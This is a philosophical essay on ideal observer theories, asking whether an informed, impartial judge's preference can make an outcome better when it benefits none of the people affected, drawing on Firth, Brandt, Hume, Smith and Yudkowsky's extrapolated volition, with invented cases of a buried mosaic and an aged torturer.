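# Ideal Observer Theories and Outcomes That Do Not Benefit the People Affected

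## The judge, the people affected, and the argument at issue

Several theories in moral philosophy explain value using an imagined judge. On these theories, one outcome is better than another if someone who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without bias or confusion would prefer it. Most defenders of these theories leave open whether such a judge exists. The judge serves to correct ordinary preferences, which often rest on ignorance, haste or self-interest.

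Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, reports that philosophers have read both David Hume and Adam Smith as holding a version of the ideal observer theory, though this reading is controversial, and that Roderick Firth gave the theory its best-known explicit defence in 1952. Much of its appeal is that it seems to let moral opinions be correct or mistaken, because people can be wrong about what the judge would prefer, without requiring anything to exist beyond ordinary facts and the attitudes of a possible mind. Richard Brandt, an early supporter whom Kawall quotes, added that the theory explains why people value advice from knowledgeable, impartial people, and why they drop their own earlier opinions once they notice the self-interest or missing information behind them.

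But the judge may prefer an outcome that does not benefit the people who live with it. An informed and impartial judge might want some old and beautiful thing to survive, even if people must make sacrifices for it and get nothing back. Can such a preference make the outcome better if nobody affected gains anything?

### Three kinds of judge

"Idealised judge" serves as the general term for three rather different figures.

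An *ideal observer* is an imagined judge, fully informed and impartial, whose preference or approval determines what is good or right. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, gives the usual traits as impartiality, knowledge of all the nonmoral facts, and a felt awareness of how things look to everyone involved. The facts must be nonmoral because it would be circular to explain rightness by appealing to an observer who already knew which acts were right. The observer instead reaches a moral verdict from facts about what happens and how it feels. On this theory, an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it, and one outcome is better than another if and only if an ideal observer would prefer it.

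An *ideal advisor* is concerned only with what is good for one particular person. She is a fully informed and rational version of that person, and what she wants for that person determines what is good for them. She does not have to be impartial, because she is on that person's side. Suppose that Maria is choosing between two cities to live in. Her ideal advisor is Maria with a complete and vivid knowledge of both lives. The better city for Maria is the one this informed Maria would want for the actual Maria, which may not be the one she would want for herself. The two wants can differ because the informed Maria knows things that the actual Maria doesn't. For example, she would want the actual Maria to carry a map, even though she knows every street and doesn't need one herself.

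The *extrapolated will* comes from writing about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal people should give to an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He proposed that it should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they were better informed, more reflective and more the people they wish to be. In his simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B. Extrapolation can also change a person's character as well as their information. In another case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs stopping. Fred is actually driven by hatred, and he hopes one day to be free of it. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would reject it. The proposal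 then combines the extrapolated wishes of all humankind and gives weight to the points on which they strongly agree.

It is easy to run together three roles here. Somebody judges. Somebody's wishes or reactions feed the judgement. And somebody lives with the outcome.

In the example of Fred and Steve, Fred's wishes are the input, an extrapolated Fred makes the judgement, and Steve's life depends on it. The extrapolation rules out the killing because a better Fred would look back on it with horror. Steve's own interest in staying alive counts only as far as that better Fred would care about it. (Yudkowsky adds that he would not help with a murder in any case, on ethical grounds of his own.) In the proposal as a whole, the beings whose wishes are used also differ from the beings affected. Humankind makes up what one can call the *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose wishes the procedure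 extrapolates and combines, but the result would affect animals too.

An ideal observer's judgement draws on the observer's own reactions, perhaps after a good deal of sympathy with the people involved, and those people live with the outcome. With an ideal advisor, these roles seem to merge, since Maria is the judge, the source of the wishes and the person affected. But the advisor is a hypothetical version of Maria who never moves to either city, and any pleasure she would take in Maria's choice is not an event in Maria's life.

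The beings in the last of these roles are the *people affected*: the actual beings whose lives differ between the two outcomes.

### Good for someone, and good for no one

*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Something is *good for someone* if it contributes to her welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) compares sentences like "it is good for him to talk to her" with sentences like "it is good that you came", which don't mention anyone who benefits. Philosophers call this unqualified goodness *goodness simpliciter*.

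Philosophers disagree about how goodness simpliciter relates to what is good for someone. John Rawls attributed to the utilitarians the view that the goodness simpliciter of an outcome is the sum of what is good for each person. On a rival view, what is good for Jack is good from Jack's point of view, and what is good simpliciter is good from the point of view of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to see what a point of view could be if both Jack and the universe have one. Positing an ideal observer would at least provide someone to hold the universe's point of view. Other philosophers keep only one of the two notions. Philippa Foot argued that talk of what is simply good is short for talk of what is good for some person whom the speaker does not mention, and Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard each maintain that nothing can be good without being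 good for someone. G. E. Moore, by contrast, found plain goodness clear enough but struggled to make sense of "good for".

An *impersonal good* is something that makes an outcome better without being good for anyone. This is a stronger notion than goodness simpliciter. A utilitarian who adds up welfare can say that one outcome is simply better than another without believing in impersonal goods, because all the welfare she counts is good for someone.

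An invented example shows the difference. A village of 100 people stands on top of an ancient mosaic. Each villager spends one day a year preserving it by clearing drains and shoring up the soil, a total of 100 days of labour a year. Nobody will ever see the mosaic, dig it up or study it. The villagers take no pride or comfort in the work, and each would have enjoyed a day's rest. A fully informed judge still prefers the village that preserves its mosaic to the village that rests.

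The outcome the judge prefers is, by stipulation, slightly worse for each of the 100 people. If it is still the better outcome, the mosaic's survival is an impersonal good.

The drains are good for the mosaic in a sense, but a benefit counts toward the sum of everyone's good only if it makes the life of some person or animal go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of an outfit that will not be good for your tan line if you wear it in the sun all day. What is good for a tan line does not plausibly belong in that sum, and neither does what is good for a mosaic.

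### Whether the preference makes the outcome better

Suppose that the judge prefers the preserved mosaic, and that the preserved mosaic is better. Which of these facts explains the other?

Plato raised an early form of this question in his dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over a death and claims to know that this is the holy thing to do. Socrates asks him what holiness is, and Euthyphro replies that it is what is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so the same act could be dear to Zeus and hateful to Cronus, which would make it both holy and unholy. They revise the definition to say that the holy is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. An English translation is available from Perseus, a digital library at Tufts University.

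Socrates argues that something is a carried thing because somebody carries it, and likewise a loved thing because somebody loves it. So a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. But Euthyphro has just agreed that the gods love the holy because it is holy, so its holiness cannot result from their love. Being holy and being dear to the gods are therefore different properties, even if exactly the same acts have both. Euthyphro has identified something that happens to holiness, that the gods love it, without explaining what holiness is. The argument depends on his concession that the gods love the holy because it is holy, which he could have refused to make.

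If an idealised judge replaces the gods, the two answers become two readings of the same theory. On the *constitutive reading*, an outcome is good because the idealised judge prefers it. On the *tracking reading*, the judge prefers an outcome because it is already good, so the preference is only evidence of its goodness, though perhaps excellent evidence. Kawall takes ideal observer theories in the constitutive way, so that actions are right because the observer has a favourable attitude towards them. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, also adopts the constitutive reading, but acknowledges that he has not ruled out the view that good judges respond to moral facts that do not depend on anyone's responses.

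In the mosaic case, the tracking reading requires something beyond the judge's preference to explain why the preserved mosaic is better. If it is better, something already made it so, and since it does nothing for the villagers, that something must be an impersonal good. A person who does not believe in impersonal goods will conclude that there was nothing for the judge to detect, and that a judge who knew everything would have preferred the rest day. That reply is not available on the constitutive reading. The preference is not a response to any prior fact about value, so it cannot be mistaken about one, and the judge already knew that the villagers would not benefit and still preferred the mosaic.

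### The argument

The difficulty takes the form of three claims, each of which has some pull.

1. If an idealised judge prefers one outcome to another, it is better.
2. An idealised judge can prefer an outcome that is better for none of the people affected.
3. One outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone.

These premises cannot all be true. In a case that premise 2 allows, such as the mosaic, premise 1 implies that the preserved mosaic is better than the rest day. By premise 3, it must then be better for someone. But the villagers are the only people whose lives differ between the two outcomes, and it is better for none of them. Premise 2 says only that such cases can happen, so the contradiction follows only if premises 1 and 3 hold without exception. The argument therefore does not apply to anyone who treats the judge's preference as a good rule of thumb.

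Taliaferro notes that some philosophers tie the theory to the approval of an actual God. An actual judge could perhaps gain from getting what it wants, so the argument is restricted to a judge whose preference counts even though satisfying it does not benefit the judge and need not benefit anyone affected. Philosophers have no settled name for such a judge, so "non-beneficiary observer" is used here for convenience.

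The general arguments for idealised judges support premise 1, and the list of traits supports premise 2. Knowledge, impartiality and an awareness of everyone's point of view do not obviously make a judge care only about welfare. *The Environmental Ethics of the Ideal Observer* (Taliaferro 1988) describes the theory as "not homocentric", but this helps only a little, since a judge who cares about animals still cares about beings whose lives can go well or badly. A remark of Kawall's counts against premise 2. He considers an observer whose view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, and replies that nobody need take this seriously until someone explains why an ideal observer would react that way. That demand is fair, but the mosaic example seems to meet it better than the weather example does, because many actual people care whether beautiful old things survive,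 whether or not anyone sees them.

Premise 3 is the *beneficiary requirement*. The philosopher Larry Temkin criticises it in *Harmful goods, harmless bads* (1993), where he calls it "the Slogan". He reports that people with quite different theoretical loyalties rely on it in many arguments in philosophy and economics, mostly without saying so. Others defend it explicitly, including Ramsay in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005).

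The argument applies to the ideal observer as it stands, but it changes for other judges. An ideal advisor's verdict is about what is good for a particular person. If a villager's advisor wants her to tend the mosaic, then on the constitutive reading tending it is good for her, and she is a beneficiary by definition. This removes the contradiction, but the definition is now open to doubt, because it may not be credible that her life goes better for tending the mosaic. Yudkowsky offered extrapolated volition as a goal for an AI, not as an account of what "better" means. Premise 1 then becomes a claim about what the AI should bring about, and it conflicts with the beneficiary requirement only if the AI should never bring about a change that makes things no better.

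### What the argument leaves out

The beneficiary requirement is a claim about ranking outcomes. It is easily confused with the weaker and more widely shared claim that whoever imposes an outcome on people owes them a justification they could accept. A person can reject the requirement, agree that the village with the preserved mosaic is better, and still deny that anyone may make the villagers dig. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rethinking the Good*, a review of a later book by Temkin, makes the same distinction. It separates the question of which of two states of affairs impartial observers should wish for from the question of whether a given agent should bring it about, which depends partly on the agent's relationship to the people concerned. The answer to the first question settles the second only for a consequentialist, who thinks that people ought always to do whatever would be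 best.

Yudkowsky's advice about friends also concerns justification. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his answer and not act on what a wiser Fred would supposedly want. This rule is about how to treat Fred, so it would hold even if the wiser Fred were right about which outcome is better. Yudkowsky confines it to humans dealing with humans, and says that a superhuman helper calls for different precautions.

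Three complaints about idealised judges also tend to get confused, and small changes to the village story distinguish them. In the original story, nobody gains. Suppose instead that the drains keep ten houses from flooding, so that ninety villagers lose a day's rest for the sake of their ten neighbours. The ninety may well have a grievance about how the gains and losses are distributed, but the beneficiary requirement is satisfied. Or suppose that the village rewards each worker with an hour alone in front of the mosaic. One of them, Anna, has read about the mosaic and looks at it properly, but feels nothing. Someone insists that the hour was still good for her.

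Whether Anna gained anything depends on what welfare is. Many philosophers accept a *resonance* requirement, according to which what is good for a person must be able to engage that person's concerns. On this view, if nothing in Anna could ever come to care about the mosaic, she received no benefit, and for her the hour was like the digging. If the view is wrong, she may have received a benefit that she is unable to care about. The beneficiary requirement cannot settle this, because it does not specify what makes someone a beneficiary.

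Anyone who keeps two of the three premises has to give up the third. Denying premise 1 means treating the judge's preference as advice or evidence, which can be outweighed by the fact that an outcome benefits no one. Denying premise 2 means arguing that knowledge and impartiality, fully thought through, would keep a judge from wanting anything that benefits no one. Denying the beneficiary requirement means accepting impersonal goods, possibly including the mosaic.

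One can also restrict the judge, granting that some informed and impartial minds would prefer the mosaic but denying that their preferences count. Campbell (2018) builds a theory of this type, in which moral value depends on the response of a spectator who is informed, rational and benevolent, and has as few other traits as possible. If benevolence means only wishing people well, such a spectator would send the villagers home to rest. But the restriction then needs a defence that does not assume what it was meant to explain. If the reason for choosing a benevolent judge is that welfare is what matters, then welfare matters independently of the judge's response.

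## The ideal observer as Roderick Firth defined it

Whether an informed and impartial judge could side with the mosaic depends on what else is true of that judge. The most careful list of traits comes from Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, a paper about what people mean when they call an act right or a state of affairs good. (The journal issue is dated March 1952, in a volume that began in 1951, so philosophers cite the paper under both years.)

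Firth proposed that to say an act is right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval, under certain conditions.

Firth called the analysis *dispositional* because it concerns how an ideal observer would react if one existed. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, because it would dissolve if somebody did. Similarly, an act can be right even if no ideal observer has ever existed to approve of it.

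He also called the analysis *absolutist*. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, explains that Firth meant "not relativistic", and that he counted an analysis as relativistic if it has to use egocentric terms, words like "I" whose meaning varies with the speaker. Suppose that "this is wrong" meant "I disapprove of this". If Ruth says that eating meat is wrong and Sam says that it isn't, each has reported an attitude, and both reports may be true. It is hard to believe that people who argue about meat don't contradict each other. On Firth's analysis, Ruth and Sam are making opposite claims about the same class of observers, so they cannot both be correct. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this ground. Many accounts that tie moral truth to somebody's state of mind have trouble explaining genuine disagreement,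 but an account that is both absolutist and dispositional can avoid this problem.

*Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* calls this a strong version of the theory because it is about the meaning of moral words. On a moderate version, the observer's traits describe only the point of view from which people should think about moral questions. The difference matters for the mosaic because, if Firth's definition is correct, an outcome that any ideal observer would prefer is better by definition. A moderate theorist can still say that someone could reach the right point of view and get the answer wrong.

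Firth called his observer "ideal" in the sense that a frictionless machine or a perfect vacuum is ideal. It has certain features to an extreme degree, which doesn't make it admirable. He found these features by looking at how people already assess one another as moral judges. They discount the opinion of somebody who didn't know the facts or who stood to gain from the answer. An ideal observer is a judge whom nobody could disqualify on grounds like these.

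Critics say that including impartiality in the definition is circular, because impartiality is itself a moral ideal and the theory was supposed to explain moral ideals. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* notes that other critics attack impartiality as undesirable, and that the two objections conflict. If philosophers dispute whether impartiality is morally desirable, it isn't an obvious moral ideal. This is a fair defence of impartiality, but it would be a poor one for adding kindness to the list, since hardly anyone disputes that kindness is a moral ideal.

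### The six conditions

Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and in other respects normal. Do any of these traits require the observer to care how anyone's life goes?

*Omniscience* rules out every kind of ignorance about matters of fact. Requiring knowledge of only the relevant facts would mean deciding which facts are relevant to a moral question, and this is hard to do without making a moral judgement first. Campbell accepts that burden and requires only that his own observer know the relevant facts. Neither requirement guarantees concern for the people affected. An omniscient observer knows exactly what the villagers lose because of the mosaic, but knowledge alone doesn't make an observer care, since a skilled torturer also knows a good deal about what his victim would enjoy.

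An *omnipercipient* observer can imagine all the actual facts, and the consequences of every possible act, simultaneously and as vividly as if she were perceiving them. Firth had in mind the old complaint that people commit crimes through a failure of imagination, and treat strangers worse than brothers because a stranger's joys and sorrows are less vivid to them.

Omnipercipience is the condition that comes closest to requiring concern for welfare, because vividly imagining someone's pain usually makes people want it to stop. But imagination alone does not guarantee that response, and a sadist who imagined the pain more vividly would presumably enjoy it more. Omnipercipience may even strengthen the case for the mosaic, since an omnipercipient observer sees every tile in full colour and no villager ever will. If vividness strengthens a judge's attachment to whatever she pictures, it strengthens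 her attachment to the mosaic as well as her sympathy for tired villagers.

*Disinterestedness*, the most technical of the conditions, means having no *particular* interests. Firth calls a property essentially particular if defining it requires a proper name or an egocentric word such as "I", "here" or "now". Being my sister is such a property, unlike being somebody's sister. A person has a particular interest in a thing if she is interested in it, believes that it has an essentially particular property, and her interest would change or disappear if she lost that belief while her other beliefs stayed the same.

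Suppose Tom, one of the villagers, says he wants ancient mosaics to survive, but stops caring about the mosaic when a surveyor tells him it lies under the next village. Although he described his interest in general terms, it was particular, because he cared only about *his* village's mosaic. If he would want the mosaic preserved no matter whose houses it lay under, his interest is general and an ideal observer could share it.

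The condition therefore rules out favouring oneself, one's family or one's country. It allows caring more about some kinds of thing than others, as long as one can describe the kind without naming anybody. A taste for order passes this test, and so do the wishes that beautiful old things should survive, that cruel people should suffer and that everyone's life should go well. Disinterestedness thus permits general benevolence but doesn't require it. It is also weaker than fairness in the ordinary sense, because it permits a dislike of all tall people.

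The observer is *dispassionate* in a matching sense that concerns emotions instead of interests. She feels no jealousy, self-love or personal hatred, because each of these is directed at someone in particular. She may still feel pity for anyone in pain, or anger at cruelty wherever it happens. In *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, Rankin (2010) argues against Jonathan Harrison's later version of the condition on the grounds that an ideal moral reaction has to come from a passionate being, because passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions within human grasp. This seems right as an objection to a judge who feels nothing, but it has less force against Firth's observer, who can feel a great deal as long as her feelings don't depend on whose misery she is looking at. However, the condition doesn't guarantee that she feels any pity, only that if she pities someone,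 she doesn't do so because of who that person is.

*Consistency* means that the observer always reacts to an act in the same way, which rules out moods and whims. It adds little, because an observer who already knows everything and has no personal ties has few reasons to change her mind. Consistency also allows her to prefer the mosaic, as long as she always does.

Finally, the observer is *otherwise normal*. Apart from her extreme traits, she has an ordinary human psychology. This rules out a knowledgeable and even-handed mind that cares about nothing, or only about the number of grains of sand on a beach.

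So five of the six conditions leave almost entirely open what the observer cares about. If any condition requires her to care about welfare, it is the remaining one, that she is otherwise normal.

Firth considered the more direct route of adding love and compassion to the list but decided against it, though he didn't think it would be a logical mistake. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he says that he is "not inclined to think that a man is necessarily a better moral judge" for having such virtues, however much better he is as a person. They seemed to him valuable in a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that usually accompany them, which the list already includes.

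Part of Firth's argument is persuasive. A nurse who loves her patients may judge their treatment well because she has paid attention to them, and someone who paid the same attention without the love might judge equally well. But without the attention and the even-handedness, what remains of compassion is minding that people suffer, and Firth claims that this makes nobody a better judge. Readers will disagree with him here if they think a moral judge needs to mind agony as well as know it perfectly. Philosophers have nonetheless often read benevolence into his theory, and Campbell gives R. M. Hare as an example. Theories that explicitly include benevolence in the definition are a separate family.

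### Two observers and one prisoner

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1955, in *The Definition of an "Ideal Observer" Theory in Ethics*, that two observers could satisfy all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. He was sympathetic to the theory, but he doubted that shared knowledge and impartiality would make everyone's attitudes agree.

Brandt's work as an amateur anthropologist helps explain why. He had spent time with the Hopi of Arizona, and in *Ethical Theory* (1959) he described how Hopi children sometimes tied up birds and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, without the adults objecting. He looked for a factual belief that might explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are compensated after death, and found none. One case from one observer's fieldwork is weak evidence, and he may have missed a difference in belief that explains it. But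 if he was right, people can agree about how much an animal suffers and still disagree about whether its suffering matters.

An invented case makes the disagreement clearer. Years ago a man called Hale tortured a stranger for amusement. The stranger has since died and left no family. Hale is now old and too frail to hurt anyone, and an official can either lock him in a bare cell for his last five years or let him spend them in modest comfort. Nobody else will ever learn what the official chose, so the cell wouldn't deter or console anyone. The official doesn't mind either way. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that just punishment benefits the person punished by curing his soul, but suppose that the cell wouldn't cure Hale, so it would be worse for him and wouldn't benefit anyone else.

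Ada and Boris both know all this. Ada is averse to all suffering, no matter whose it is, and she prefers that Hale be comfortable. Boris wants people who torture others for amusement to suffer, and he prefers the cell. (His wish has to be about torture for amusement and not about "wrongdoing", since Firth's observer starts only from non-ethical facts.)

Ada and Boris both seem to meet every condition. They know the same facts, and each pictures Hale's five years in the cell and the stranger's terror as vividly as the other does. Neither has anything against Hale personally, and each would say the same about anyone with his history. Both are consistent. If one of them is abnormal, it may well be Ada, since most people seem to have some wish to see torturers suffer and few are averse to all suffering.

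Firth's definition refers to what *any* ideal observer would prefer. So neither the cell nor comfort is the better outcome, because Ada wouldn't prefer the cell and Boris wouldn't prefer comfort. The outcomes can hardly be equally good either, if that means that any ideal observer would be indifferent between them, because neither Ada nor Boris is. On this analysis, the question of which outcome is better has no answer.

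The same point changes the argument about the mosaic. Its first premise was that one outcome is better than another if *an* idealised judge prefers it. Taken literally, this would make comfort better than the cell because Ada prefers it, and the cell better than comfort because Boris prefers that, which is impossible. Firth's theory supports only the weaker premise that an outcome is better if *every* ideal observer would prefer it. For the preserved mosaic to be better than the day of rest, every qualified observer would have to prefer it, and a single one who cares only about the villagers is enough to prevent that. This gives the defender of the beneficiary requirement some of what she wanted, because the mosaic's survival then doesn't count as an impersonal good. But she must also accept that a single observer who loves old and beautiful things is enough to prevent the day of rest from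 being better, although all 100 villagers would enjoy it.

Firth replied to Brandt in the same issue of the journal and didn't relativise his theory. Someone who keeps his definition can accept that moral questions have no answer wherever qualified observers would differ, though there might be a great many such questions. She can instead predict that no differences would last, but this is a prediction about human psychology that nobody can test, because no one is omniscient. Or she can treat any lasting difference as a sign that the definition is missing a condition, but then someone has to say what the condition is. Requiring aversion to all suffering would disqualify Boris, and requiring a desire for retribution would disqualify Ada, but either requirement would settle Hale's case by choosing who judges it.

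Another response is to give up the absolutism. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* cites Thomas Carson's *The Status of Morality* (1984) as a version of the theory that allows ideal observers to disagree. The simplest way to relativise the theory is to say that an outcome is better relative to a person if she would prefer it once she had all the traits of an ideal observer. So if Ann would then agree with Ada, comfort is better relative to Ann, and if her neighbour Ben would agree with Boris, the cell is better relative to him.

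The relativised theory gives every question of this kind an answer for each person, but it explains disagreement less well. When Ann says that the cell is worse and Ben says that it is better, each may be right relative to themselves, much as Ruth and Sam were when they only reported their own attitudes. The conflict with the beneficiary requirement also returns, because the cell is better relative to Ben even though it is better for nobody. On the absolutist theory, Ada's dissent was enough to prevent that result, but on a relativised theory her dissent does not affect what is better relative to Ben.

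Taliaferro rejects Carson's relativism. In *Relativizing the Ideal Observer Theory* (1988), he defends an objectivist version of Firth's theory and sees no reason to suppose that ideal observers would disagree. His position is more plausible if the observer has a felt awareness of everyone's point of view, which he counts among the usual traits and which seems to require more than Firth's vivid picturing. Yet observers who share this awareness might still respond differently. If Boris felt Hale's misery from the inside, he might stop wanting it. But he would also have to feel what the stranger went through, which could just as easily make him want the cell more.

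### What "otherwise normal" can justify

Much therefore depends on the vaguest of the six conditions, that the observer be otherwise normal. If a normal human being cares about other people's welfare, then so does the observer, who is therefore sympathetic even though Firth did not list sympathy as a condition.

One reason to make the observer human in this way is that people need to be able to work out what she would prefer, and they can do this better if she resembles them. Kawall gives a reason to doubt that this requires much resemblance. A biologist can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate, and people can likewise predict an ideal observer's reactions without taking up her standpoint. Their predictions only need to be reliable. Kawall also quotes the philosopher Cynthia Stark, who points out that Firth never recommends that people emulate the observer when they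 reason about particular situations, which makes it less important whether they could.

A better answer is to compare moral words with colour words. On a common view, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a normal human observer in ordinary light. Few people think this standard must also be justified to creatures with different eyes, because "yellow" is a human word for something that humans see. If "good" is similarly a word for what humans would favour when informed and impartial, then a human psychology belongs in the definition.

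This justifies including all ordinary human concerns, and ordinary people care about many things besides welfare. They want beautiful things to survive, and they want cruel people to suffer for their cruelty. A theorist who appeals to normality therefore cannot include sympathy and exclude these other concerns on the ground that only sympathy is normal. If "normal" means within the usual range of human variation, Boris qualifies and probably Ada does too, and the disagreement about Hale remains. If it means having the average amount of every human concern, there may be just one normal psychology and so no disagreement. But then Hale's fate depends on how vindictive people are on average, and it is hard to see why that should make one outcome better than the other.

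Campbell's pared-down spectator avoids the problem because she has no taste for mosaics or retribution unless the theorist gives her one. But if a theorist reduced Firth's observer to the other five traits, the observer might have no preferences at all, since none of those traits supplies any. Campbell's spectator has preferences only because she is benevolent by definition.

Kawall suggests a different replacement, an observer who is unimpaired, omniscient and virtuous, and he concedes that it would need an independent account of the virtues. He proposes that people can learn how such an observer would react by studying admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who set up a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. Day would be a good guide to an observer who cares about the poor, but someone who studied a devoted conservator of ancient buildings instead would probably get a different answer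 about the mosaic. A theorist who preferred Day because she helped people would already be assuming that helping people is what counts.

The "otherwise normal" condition can therefore support the claim that the observer cares about welfare to some extent, which is enough to exclude the completely indifferent judge. But it doesn't show that she cares only about welfare, or that the villagers' rest must matter more to her than the mosaic. Firth's reason for leaving out compassion also makes it awkward to rely on the condition for more than some concern for welfare. If minding that people suffer doesn't make anyone a better moral judge, it is strange for the observer's verdict on Hale to depend on how much a normal person minds.

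## Spectators who judge by sympathy or benevolence

Firth left compassion off his list, but two centuries earlier David Hume and Adam Smith had described moral judges who approve or disapprove because they share other people's feelings. Such a judge might give us a reason to reject the second premise, that an idealised judge can prefer an outcome that is better for none of the people affected. The villagers would enjoy a day's rest from clearing the drains, and the mosaic feels nothing, so it is hard to see what a sympathetic judge could like about the village that keeps clearing them.

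### Hume's general point of view

"Sympathy" here means sharing a feeling, roughly what people now call empathy. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume compares people to strings wound to the same tension, so that the motion of one passes to the rest. Because nobody perceives another person's feeling directly, an observer forms a lively idea of it from its causes or effects, and that idea then turns into the feeling itself. Hume writes that even before an operation began, the sight of the instruments and heated irons would fill him with pity and terror.

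Hume uses sympathy to explain why people approve of character traits that do not benefit them. A trait pleases an observer if it is useful or immediately agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. Generosity is useful to others, and prudence is useful mainly to the prudent person. Wit is agreeable to the people who hear it, and a cheerful temper is agreeable to the person who has it. In each case somebody gets a benefit or a pleasure, and the observer takes pleasure in it through sympathy.

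Hume has to explain why people, who sympathise more with their neighbours than with strangers, give the same approval to the same trait in China as in England. He replies that they correct for their position, as they do with their eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, an employer may feel more affection for a diligent servant than a reader of history feels for Marcus Brutus, but the employer doesn't therefore call the servant the better man. People judge character from a *general point of view*, in which they set aside their own interests and share the feelings of the person they are judging and of those who deal with him. They need this point of view in order to talk to each other, because they would constantly contradict one another if each spoke only from his own position.

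Geoffrey Sayre-McCord denies that this makes Hume an ideal observer theorist, because ordinary people cannot anticipate what an omniscient judge would feel, and so such a judge couldn't give them a shared standard. Campbell thinks this takes too narrow a view of ideal observer theories, since Hume's viewpoint is idealised even though it doesn't require omniscience. Either way, approval from the general point of view seems to require a beneficiary.

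Hume himself raises an objection to this. People still esteem a generous man in a dungeon, even though he can't help anybody. As Hume puts it, "Virtue in rags is still virtue." If esteem came from sympathy with the people a virtue helps, it ought to disappear when the virtue helps nobody. Hume answers that the imagination passes easily from a cause to its usual effect, even when something blocks the effect. A well-designed house pleases people who know that nobody will ever live in it, and fertile land pleases them even if the country is uninhabited.

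A buried mosaic is a lot like the empty house. It would delight anyone who saw it, and only the soil prevents that. So a judge of this kind could take some pleasure in the mosaic while knowing that it will never please anyone else. She likes it because such things usually give people pleasure, so her approval depends on benefit in general but doesn't require that anyone benefit in this case.

She might still prefer the day of rest, because the villagers' tiredness is real and the visitors' delight is only imaginary. Hume says that a spectator takes more pleasure in a benefit that occurs than in one that is blocked, and he notes that a person can dislike a badly planned house yet refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. But suppose that preserving the mosaic took each villager one minute a year. Her sympathy with a hundred barely noticeable losses might then be weaker than her pleasure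 in contemplating the mosaic, and the second premise needs only one such case.

A defender could reply that Hume was explaining judgements of character, where it makes sense to ignore bad luck, since the dungeon isn't the prisoner's fault. On this view, a judge who ranks outcomes should sympathise only with feelings that somebody will have. This correction is reasonable but large, because on Smith's account people often sympathise with feelings that nobody has.

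### Smith's impartial spectator

*Of the Sense of Propriety*, the first part of Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gives a different account of sympathy. Smith argues that we cannot sense what another person feels, even if he is our brother and is being tortured on the rack. We have to imagine ourselves in his situation, and we then feel a weaker version of what we would feel there. Smith uses this to explain why a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and balances along with him.

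Sympathy in this sense can involve any passion, including joy and resentment. It depends more on the situation than on the feeling the other person shows. A man's fury tends to set onlookers against him until they learn what provoked him. Onlookers may also blush for a rude man who feels no embarrassment, because they imagine how embarrassed they would be in his place.

For Smith, a spectator approves of someone's feeling if it matches what the spectator feels when imagining that person's situation. Actual bystanders are often ignorant or biased, so anyone who wants to deserve approval, and not just get it, learns to imagine a fair and well-informed bystander, the *impartial spectator*. Ben-Moshe emphasises that people construct this spectator from their ordinary experience of judging others and finding that others judge them, and denies that the spectator fuses everyone's desires into one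 system.

Two of Smith's cases show how far the spectator's feelings can be from those of the person he feels for. The first is a man who has lost his reason but laughs and perhaps sings, unaware that anything is wrong. Onlookers pity him more than they pity almost anyone else, but they can't be sharing his misery, because he isn't miserable. Smith explains that each of them imagines being reduced to the same condition while keeping enough reason to understand it, which he says is perhaps impossible.

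The second case is pity for the dead. People think how miserable it must be to lose the light of the sun, to lie in a cold grave, and to fade from the memory of friends. Smith says none of this affects the happiness of the dead. Those who pity them imagine their own living souls in the dead bodies, and he calls the result an "illusion of the imagination". He thinks the illusion is useful because it makes people dread death, and this dread restrains them from injustice.

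Sympathy can also support a preference for something that helps nobody. Suppose that a sailor with no family is buried in the village churchyard, and that the villagers can either spend a day each year tending his grave or stay at home. They don't enjoy the work or find it consoling, and neglecting the grave wouldn't make anyone less afraid to commit murder. A spectator who imagines lying there forgotten may want the villagers to tend the grave, even though the sailor would gain nothing and they would lose a day each year. This preference comes from fellow-feeling, whereas a preference for the mosaic might come from a taste for beautiful objects.

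Fellow-feeling does not always make a judge kind. Smith writes that spectators go along with a wronged hero's resentment against the people who betrayed him. A spectator who imagines being the stranger whom Hale tortured could share the stranger's anger and prefer the bare cell, even though the stranger is dead and the cell benefits nobody.

Smith describes a second kind of sympathy that might help. Ben-Moshe points out that late in the book Smith writes about imagining being the other person, rather than oneself in that person's situation. A spectator who imagined being the dead sailor would find nothing to pity, and would let the villagers stay at home. If he imagined being the man who has lost his reason, he would find someone cheerful.

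This correction seems right in the sailor's case, but it is less clearly right for the man who laughs and sings. Few parents would choose his condition for a child, even if the child were guaranteed always to be content. If they are right that the condition is bad for the person who has it, then the first kind of sympathy responded to a real misfortune that the second missed. A spectator who doesn't already know whether the man's life is going badly can't tell which kind of sympathy to trust.

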